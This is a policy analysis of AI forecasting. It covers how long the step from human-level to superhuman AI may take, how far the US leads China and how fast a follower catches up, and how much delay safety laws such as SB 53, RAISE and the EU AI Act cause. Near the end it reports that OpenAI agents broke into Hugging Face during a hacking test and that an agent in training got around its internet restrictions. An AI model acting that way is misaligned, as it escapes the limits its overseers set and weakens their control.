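| AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Simulation | More than 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
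| Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Simulation adjusted by judgement | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Model at his settings | 1 year (single figure) | None given |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Weak general AI | Superintelligent AI | Crowd forecast | 29.9 months | Middle half 8 to 120 months |
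| Metaculus, February 2025 | Weak general AI | Superintelligent oracle | Crowd forecast | 19.1 months | Middle half 5 to 98 months |

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 figures in the table cover the time until superintelligence, but its October 2026 figures end earlier, at top-expert-dominating AI. The drop from over three years to 18 months or less therefore doesn't show that the project shortened its forecast. The change to the model in August made its predicted takeoff slower.

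The Metaculus questions start the interval at a different point, the arrival of weakly general AI. Such an AI might fall well short of replacing an AI company's programmers, in which case the interval starts earlier and looks longer. The forecasters also had to allow for wars, regulation and anything else that might hold AI back. Because their forecast already includes an unknown amount of regulation, a country can't use it to work out how much a new rule would delay its own AI development.

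The table omits some well-known estimates because they cover different periods. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy mostly covers the period before human-level AI, which he considers the more important point of disagreement. His later work with Tom Houlden for Forethought covers the period from the arrival of the Automated Coder until software reaches its limits.

Surveys of expected dates don't give a reliable estimate of the interval either. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that can do every task better than people can also do every job, so the 69 years between the answers mostly reflect the wording. An interval calculated by subtracting one surveyed date from another could be wrong by decades.

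### How much AI speeds up research now

The interval hasn't begun by the AI Futures Project's definition, so nobody can check these forecasts directly. The nearest evidence is how much AI already speeds up the work of AI companies. In February 2026, METR suggested that measuring this speedup directly would narrow the range of forecasts much more than time horizons, which are too poorly defined to show how quickly their growth will accelerate. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published by August, similarly gives estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers more weight than time horizons or company revenue.

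Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming and AI research vary widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, compared with 1.25 times seven months earlier. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated the speed-up for all AI research labour at 1.7 times.

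Kokotajlo settled on an estimate that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast. He subtracts 1 from this speed-up to count only the gain from AI, and assumes that the gain doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder to arrive when programmers work 20 times as fast, so the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. If today's speed-up were 4 times, the same calculation would give 13 months, and METR's lowest figure for the speed-up would give about 44.

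This evidence bears more on when the interval starts than on how long it lasts. If coding takes up half the time of a research project and the rest of the work stays the same, making the coding 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. After the Automated Coder arrives, the length of the interval therefore depends more on the time spent choosing experiments, running them and learning from the results.

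P-Zero Research's test comes closer to this. According to Halstead, its preliminary results put Anthropic's model Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. If that holds for research in general, AI may already have much of the judgement it needs when it takes over the coding, and the interval could be short. But researchers often choose between projects years before anyone knows which was better, and a test with verifiable answers is likely to leave out such choices.

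The forecasters have also compared AI 2027 with what has happened since. They find that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. The speed-up of AI research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the starting point. This measure is the most relevant to takeoff, so the scenario's better record on the others is weak evidence for its account of what happens after AI automates research.

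In a December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much evidence about the speed of takeoff in the coming year, and that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the parameters. The largest change to the takeoff forecasts in August came from adding retraining time, which the model had left out. The forecasters could have made that correction without any new data.

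### What the median leaves out

Someone deciding whether a country can adopt a safety rule without falling behind needs to know how likely the interval is to be shorter than the country's lead, and how likely it is to last a decade, long enough to revise the rule or negotiate a common one. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's raw lead at four to eight months, as Gan reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Every median interval in the table is longer than that, but that doesn't make a shorter one unlikely.

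The table below gives a rough calculation of how much the spread matters. It combines the shortest and longest medians that Gan reports with the shortest and longest 90th percentiles. He gives only the ranges, so some pairs may not match any actual forecast. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the interval follows a bell curve, a common choice for quantities that could plausibly be several times larger or smaller than the median.

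| Median | 90th percentile | Chance of less than 6 months | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.6 years | 37% | 2% |
| 9 months | 15.5 years | 43% | 14% |
| 18 months | 3.6 years | 5% | 0.3% |
| 18 months | 15.5 years | 27% | 15% |

Two forecasters could both give a median of 18 months, yet one could put the chance that the interval is shorter than a six-month lead at 5 per cent and the other at 27 per cent. The second forecaster would also give a much higher chance to a very long interval. Both percentages are probably too high, because they come from smooth curves that leave out the months a company needs to train a new model.

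The spread of the Metaculus forecast can be read directly, without assuming a curve. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability on an interval shorter than about 8 months and a quarter on one longer than ten years. The lower figure is also the top of the AI Futures Project's range for the lead. A policy designed only for the Metaculus median of two and a half years would ignore these short and long intervals, which together hold half the probability.

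The chance of a short interval may also depend on when it starts. In the December 2025 model, research taste drove takeoff at least as quickly as in AI 2027 in 17 per cent of simulations. Among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, the share was about 35 per cent. The share is higher partly because some of the same parameters speed up progress before and after that milestone, and partly because the forecasters assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding will also improve quickly at research taste. If they are right, a country that reaches human-level AI unexpectedly early should also consider a short interval more likely. Kokotajlo isn't sure they are right. He thinks a late start could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

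## How far ahead the leader is and how fast a rival catches up

Most recent tests of American and Chinese models give figures similar to the AI Futures Project's raw lead of four to eight months. Comparisons of computing power suggest a much longer lead, and some published scores suggest almost none.

### Chips suggest a longer lead than models do

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander equates America's tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips has the computing power the leader had about 20 months ago, which is within Alexander's range.

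Chinese models are closer to American ones than the tenfold difference in chips would suggest, so something besides chips must be narrowing the gap. Alexander's explanation is that most advances in one country soon spread to the other, sometimes by theft. He sees no strong evidence that Chinese companies get more out of each chip. The tenfold figure also covers whole countries. American developers compete with each other for chips and use many of them to serve customers, so their largest training runs needn't be ten times the size of the largest Chinese ones.

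### Months behind on tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is not a direct measure of China's lag, although most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

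A small difference in score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GLM-5.1, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released two weeks before Kimi, scored 149.9, just short of what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. The 1.7-point gap between the two Chinese models is well within Epoch's margin of error, but it changes the lag by three months.

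CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. By this measure, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were only two months old.

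Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so its estimate of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

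Bloomberg Intelligence estimated a much smaller gap in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It put the top Chinese models just 3 per cent behind their American rivals on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But a percentage gap in scores doesn't measure how many months behind a model is. V4 Pro was also only three points behind on the mathematics competition, though it was eight months behind overall.

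In cybersecurity tests, the gap is about half a year. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

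The size of the lead also depends on the date, because each country's best model improves in jumps. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* disputes that China had caught up, though it acknowledges that Kimi K3's benchmark results suggested this at face value. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the meantime, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

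By late November, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was wide again, with the best American model scoring 65 and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap widened partly because Artificial Analysis had added new tests to the index. The article projects that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months.

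| Source | What it compares | Distance behind the leader | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | China's total computing power | A tenth as much, equated with 1 to 2 years | Late 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight models | 4 months on average | From January 2026 |
| CAISI, tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 |
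| UK AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware, projection | Chinese models | Up to 9 months | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, judgement | The follower in its scenario | 4 to 8 months | 2026 |

The lag in months can also understate how much progress the follower still has to make. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The best American score on the index had since risen nine points, from 51 to 60. Epoch's average lag of four months likewise corresponds to eight points. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover.

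### Why open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for China

American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. If one of these companies released a very strong open-weight model, the open-weight lag would shrink even if China made no progress. Epoch AI earlier estimated the open-weight lag at three months, compared with an average of seven months for Chinese models. American open-weight models may account for some of the difference.

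Chinese companies also keep some models closed. This made no difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index. But if the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if China kept pace.

Comparisons of released models leave out the ones that companies keep for themselves. The interval between human-level and superhuman AI could begin with a model that a company uses internally months before releasing it to the public. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than the tests suggest, and it is smaller if the reverse is true.

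### Export controls, copying and theft

The United States had few controls on exports of AI chips to China until about 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. Chinese developers have since relied largely on stockpiled American chips and on chips smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about 1.7 times as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China. In one scenario with aggressive exports, China would add more than the United States.

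These ratios describe one year's new chips. If total computing power settled at the same ratios and doubled every six months, America's chip lead would be about 30 months, 20 months, or less than five months. Export policy could change the lead by two years.

In late 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, Tom's Hardware reports. Chinese companies had been renting the chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which let them train models without bringing the chips into China. The region then had spare capacity, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it couldn't get enough chips. DeepSeek is switching to chips made by Huawei. Alexander's summary of the projections covers sales and smuggling but not rentals, so it is hard to tell which ratio came closest to what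 happened.

According to The Business Times, Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, credits China's progress to growing expertise and to models that run well on Chinese hardware, and he thinks this progress raises questions about the usefulness of export controls. But the controls may slow Chinese developers even while those developers gain ground, and the postponed releases suggest that chips still limit them. Anthropic, which competes with these developers and so has an interest in the outcome, warns that China could catch up "on the back of American compute".

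Besides using chips, a follower can benefit from the leader's work through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. American developers also obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from.

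Theft of model weights would have a more sudden effect than distillation, because a thief gets the finished model at once, while a distiller has to query it many times and train another model on the answers. Published research is the hardest channel to close, because a company can't withdraw an idea after its rivals have read it.

### How long the leader could stand still

Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slow more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because "lead" can mean either the raw lead or the catch-up time. Gan shows that the catch-up time can be twice the raw lead, or shorter than it.

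His follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the gap to the leader, so it adds more when the gap is large. If the gap is G, then:

follower's monthly progress = a + d × G

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks by this amount every month. The follower gains less from diffusion as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, T:

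T = ln(1 + u) / d

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u = d × G / a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

The raw lead follows from the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's monthly progress. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

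If u is zero, the ratio is 1, so a follower that copies nothing needs exactly the raw lead to catch up. The ratio rises with u.

Gan takes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is therefore 2, so u must be about 3.9. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is u / (1 + u), or about 80 per cent. The formula for T gives d as 13 per cent a month. The table shows what happens after the leader stops, with the initial gap set at 100.

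| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 80 per cent figure is calculated from the two inputs, and nobody has measured it. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a raw lead of four months would mean that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and a raw lead of eight months would mean 58 per cent. The tests described above support a raw lead in this range, but the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement that nobody has been able to check, because no leader has ever stopped.

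### A follower with more chips

Gan's full model adds growing computing power and research feedback. To match the same two inputs, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. The follower's own research then runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability. Research pace in this model is proportional to the square root of research computing power, so the follower does as much research as a country with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power.

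That is much less than the 10 per cent that Alexander attributes to China. If both countries devote the same share of their chips to research, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power moves at about 32 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan calculates that followers at 27 and 42 per cent of the leader's pace would catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months respectively, and China would fall between the two. The table covers other ratios, all with a raw lead of six months.

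| Leader's computing power compared with the follower's | Follower's own research pace, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| About 58 times (Gan's main case) | 13% | 12 months |
| 31 times | 18% | Between 9.1 and 12 months |
| 10 times | 32% | Between 7.6 and 9.1 months |
| Twice | 71% | 6 months |
| Equal | 100% | 4.4 months |

A follower with the same computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. The leader took six months to cover the same ground because it had fewer chips at the time than the follower can use today. If large chip sales brought China close to equality in computing power, the United States could have a six-month raw lead but a catch-up time of less than five months.

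A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by holding back the follower's research or by making its own work harder to copy. In Gan's main case, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as a chip shortage might, adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and halving the diffusion of the leader's work to the follower adds 2.9. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether they are feasible.

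### When a slower leader slows its follower

When a leader slows down without stopping, the follower has less to copy and slows too, like the water-skier behind Sheehan's speedboat. If the leader in the 12-month example halves its pace, after a year the gap is half its original size and the follower's pace has fallen by 40 per cent. Eventually the follower also moves at half its original pace, and the gap settles at 37 per cent of its original size.

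The leader still gives up some security. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.8, so stopping later would be more dangerous. The loss looks smaller in the raw lead, which falls only from 6 months to 4.5 because both countries now make less progress each month.

The follower overtakes only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and does so for long enough. In Gan's full model, the leader avoids this by using at least 0.86 per cent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5 per cent, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. At 0.86 per cent, the leader takes almost four years to reach superhuman AI instead of 18 months, and has no lead left when it gets there.

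This very low threshold depends on the follower doing little research of its own. By the same formula, the leader would need to spend 5 per cent of its computing power on capability research if the follower had a tenth of the leader's total computing power, and 25 per cent if it had half. A leader with twice the follower's computing power could therefore cut its research by at most half without eventually losing the lead.

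The model also assumes that the leader's slowdown affects the follower immediately. A Chinese developer that had not yet used all the published research, or all the outputs it had collected from American models, could keep advancing on that backlog for a while. If only some American companies slowed down, it could also copy from the others. Gan also fixes the follower's research effort in advance, but a government that saw a chance to take the lead might well buy more chips and hire more researchers.

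Export controls and defences against distillation widen the American lead as long as China depends on American technology, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. If DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips succeeds and its researchers learn to train models without the outputs of American ones, a slowdown in the United States will do less to slow China.

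## What safety rules cost in money and in months

If the United States leads by four to eight months, a rule that delays its AI developers by a week would barely reduce the lead, but a rule that delays them by half a year could end it. The laws that now apply to leading AI developers don't require a company to stop and wait, so they probably cause far less than half a year of delay.

### What the laws require

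California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those that also earn over $500 million a year. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists these duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing the risk of catastrophes, meaning events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must publish a report before it releases a new model and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

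New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect in January 2027. The text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership, renew that statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The required report on a new model needn't delay its release, because the developer can publish it the same day. The technical description that developers usually publish with a model counts as the report if it has the required contents.

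Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and most of it takes effect in January 2027. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, every year from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors must have expertise in the safety of the most advanced models and no financial conflicts. They check whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A large developer must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems, send monthly updates to those who use it, and brief its directors every quarter. These requirements take staff time, but a company can keep training its next model during an annual audit.

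Complying with all three laws costs much less than three times as much as complying with one, because they overlap heavily. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so a company can use much of the same risk assessment in every state. It can meet both California's and New York's incident-report deadlines by following the shorter one. New York can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

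The European Union's AI Act applies from a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations. Above it, a developer must evaluate its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). A company may have to notify the Commission before training has finished, because it plans its computing power in advance and can estimate the total, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Notifying the Commission is much quicker than asking for its permission would be. But the lower threshold also covers smaller developers, for whom the same paperwork takes up a larger share of the budget. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros.

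None of these duties requires a company to get an official's approval before it trains or releases a model. The closest they come to requiring a halt is holding a company to its own framework. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so a promise there to halt above some level of risk becomes a legal obligation. The developer can still rewrite the framework, though in New York it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

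SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures and a shutdown mechanism before training began and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### How much compliance costs

The official estimate for SB 53 covers the government's costs, so it is little help in estimating what companies pay. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. The committee analyzed a draft that included annual audits from 2030. The Senate's analysts repeated the figures for the final bill, although legislators had dropped the audits and moved incident reporting to another agency.

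The Future Society, a nonprofit, estimated companies' costs under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) adds up the cost of internal tests, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

| Computing power used to train the model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
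|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 calculations | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls steeply as models get larger because the paperwork stays much the same. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for tighter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. But it assumed San Francisco salaries and allowed for a failed first outside evaluation, both of which raise the estimate.

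Its assumptions about time are more worrying than those about money. It assumes that five people need three months to run the extra internal tests on the smallest model and 5.3 months on the largest, and it counts only their salaries as a cost. If a rule made the developer wait for those five people to finish, a €1.4 million expense would also mean a delay of more than five months, which is most of the American lead.

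In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and that Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, spends $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and they suggested multiplying his estimate by ten, which gives 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, which includes location checks on chips and outside audits, which Illinois has since adopted.

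The percentage depends heavily on the predicted cost of GPT-6. In 2025, supporters of SB 53 said the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their most advanced models. Testing that costs $25 million is 2.5 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion model, not counting any delay.

Krishnan objects in Strange Loop Canon that the costs nobody can itemise are larger than the direct ones. When more people have to agree on each step, a company tries fewer ideas. Ambitious young researchers may not want to work under more compliance rules. Legal uncertainty makes managers cautious. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 2001 attacks.

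Krishnan has little evidence that these costs are large for AI developers, beyond his comparison with Facebook's legal department. On hiring, a reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want some care taken in building advanced AI, and that many had gone to Anthropic. Krishnan himself says the leading companies already spend enormous sums on testing. New York's legislators found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what a company already does adds some legal risk and paperwork, but doesn't add a step to the research.

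Alexander has better evidence about the current laws, because his 1 per cent figure comes from people inside the companies and includes an allowance for friction. It is still an informal guess from an unstated number of people. Experience with SB 53 can't settle the question yet. American companies kept releasing leading models after it took effect, but a slowdown of a few per cent would be too small to see in their release dates.

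### From a percentage to a delay

If tenfold computing power is worth one to two years, as Alexander assumes, the delay from a rule that makes training more expensive is:

delay = log10(1 + extra cost) × (1 to 2 years)

If safety rules add 2 per cent to the cost of training, the delay is 0.0086 × (1 to 2 years), or about three to six days. Alexander also considers the possibility that he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten, and that there will eventually be ten such burdens. One burden of 10 per cent would delay the country by two to four weeks. Ten would double the cost of training and cause a delay of about four to seven months, roughly the size of the American lead. He accepts that burdens of this size could tip a close race.

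Under Gan's arrival formula, introduced earlier, a longer interval means a longer delay. Suppose a rule takes a tenth of the computing power that a company uses for capability research throughout the interval, reducing research from 50 to 45 per cent of the company's total. The company then reaches superhuman AI about 0.4 months late if the interval would otherwise have lasted 9 months, 0.6 months late if 18, and 0.8 months late if 36. The delay stays below 28 days however long the interval, because computing power doubles every six months in this model and the company makes up the lost tenth in 28 days.

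If the stock of chips were fixed instead of growing, the same cut would add 5.4 per cent to any interval, so the delay would keep rising with the interval's length, from about half a month for a 9-month interval to about two months for a 36-month one.

For a smaller cut, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives a delay of 0.11 months when research loses one percentage point of a company's total computing power, or 0.15 months with a 36-month interval. One point of the total is 2 per cent of the research share, and the delay of three to five days is close to the result from Alexander's figures. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both methods essentially calculate how long computing power takes to grow by 2 per cent and assume that it grows quickly.

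The delay also depends on which work loses computing power. If a company takes chips for safety work from customer services, it loses revenue, but its capability research continues at full speed. The AI Futures Project has suggested that governments could deliberately slow companies down by reserving 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research, which by Gan's formula would delay superhuman AI by about 15 months in the 18-month case.

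The same formula can be used to test Krishnan's objection. Friction affects people as well as chips, so it makes sense to treat it as a slowdown of all research. Compliance that made research 10 per cent slower throughout an 18-month interval would cause a delay of 1.2 months. A six-month delay would require a 39 per cent slowdown over the same interval. That seems very unlikely for laws that mostly require reports, but a much smaller slowdown would matter if the lead were only a month or two.

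### Rules that make a company wait

A gate is a rule that blocks the next step until a test, audit or approval is complete. Three gates of 30 days each delay a company by three months if all capability research stops and the company never makes up the lost time. The delay is the same whether the interval between human-level and superhuman AI is nine months or ten years.

In Gan's model, the company recovers part of the loss because new chips keep arriving while it waits. The table applies his formula to several kinds of rule. The gates begin a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the original interval.

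| Effect of the rule | Delay, 9-month interval | Delay, 18-month interval | Delay, 36-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 2% of research computing power | 0.07 months | 0.11 months | 0.15 months |
| Takes 10% of research computing power | 0.4 months | 0.6 months | 0.8 months |
| Slows all research by 10% | 0.8 months | 1.2 months | 1.6 months |
| Three 30-day gates, new chips make up part of the loss | 2.2 months | 1.8 months | 1.1 months |
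| Three 30-day gates, nothing made up | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

A continuous burden causes more delay in a longer interval because it lasts longer. The gates cause less delay in a longer interval because there is more time to use the extra chips, but a gate just before the last step causes the full 30 days of delay in every case.

How much a gate delays a country also depends on what the company may do while it waits. If the gate applies only to public release, the company can keep using the new model to develop the next one. It loses sales, and the country loses some of the benefit of wide use, but the next capability level needn't arrive any later. A ban on internal use delays the country more during the interval, because the company has to do its research with an older, less productive model. A gate on large training runs still allows small experiments.

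A regulator could shorten the wait by letting evaluators test intermediate versions during training, leaving only the final checks for the end. But the 30-day wait applies only to a model that passes. If a model fails, the company has to fix the problem and have the model tested again, and it can't know in advance how long that will take. An understaffed regulator could cause long waits even for safe models. California planned on eight staff to handle reports and enforcement, which might be far too few to approve every new model.

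### How long companies have stopped

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work for safety reasons, though no law required it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

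OpenAI stopped much more in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

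The August pauses suggest that a company can deal with a specific problem in a few weeks. If OpenAI had stopped all capability research for two weeks, the eventual delay under Gan's formula would have been about five days if the pause came near the start of an 18-month interval, and almost two weeks if it came near the end. The actual pause covered only part of that research, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A legal gate could last longer, because the company would have to satisfy an official as well as its own staff. The companies also chose when to restart while competing with each other, so their pauses may have been shorter than a cautious regulator would have wanted. September's open-ended pause is more like what would happen if a model failed a gate.

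### What rules give back

Safety rules can also protect a country's lead, most directly by making model weights harder to steal. California and New York require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and they can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own description. A theft of the best American model's weights could wipe out a six-month lead in models at once, so a rule that delays developers by six days would be worth the delay if it cut the chance of such a theft by about 3 percentage points.

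Nobody has measured whether these laws reduce the chance by that much. The laws let developers set their own security standard, and Krishnan points out that companies already protect weights worth billions of dollars. He also doubts that theft explains much of China's progress. But the benefit doesn't depend on past thefts, because weights become more valuable to steal as models approach superhuman ability.

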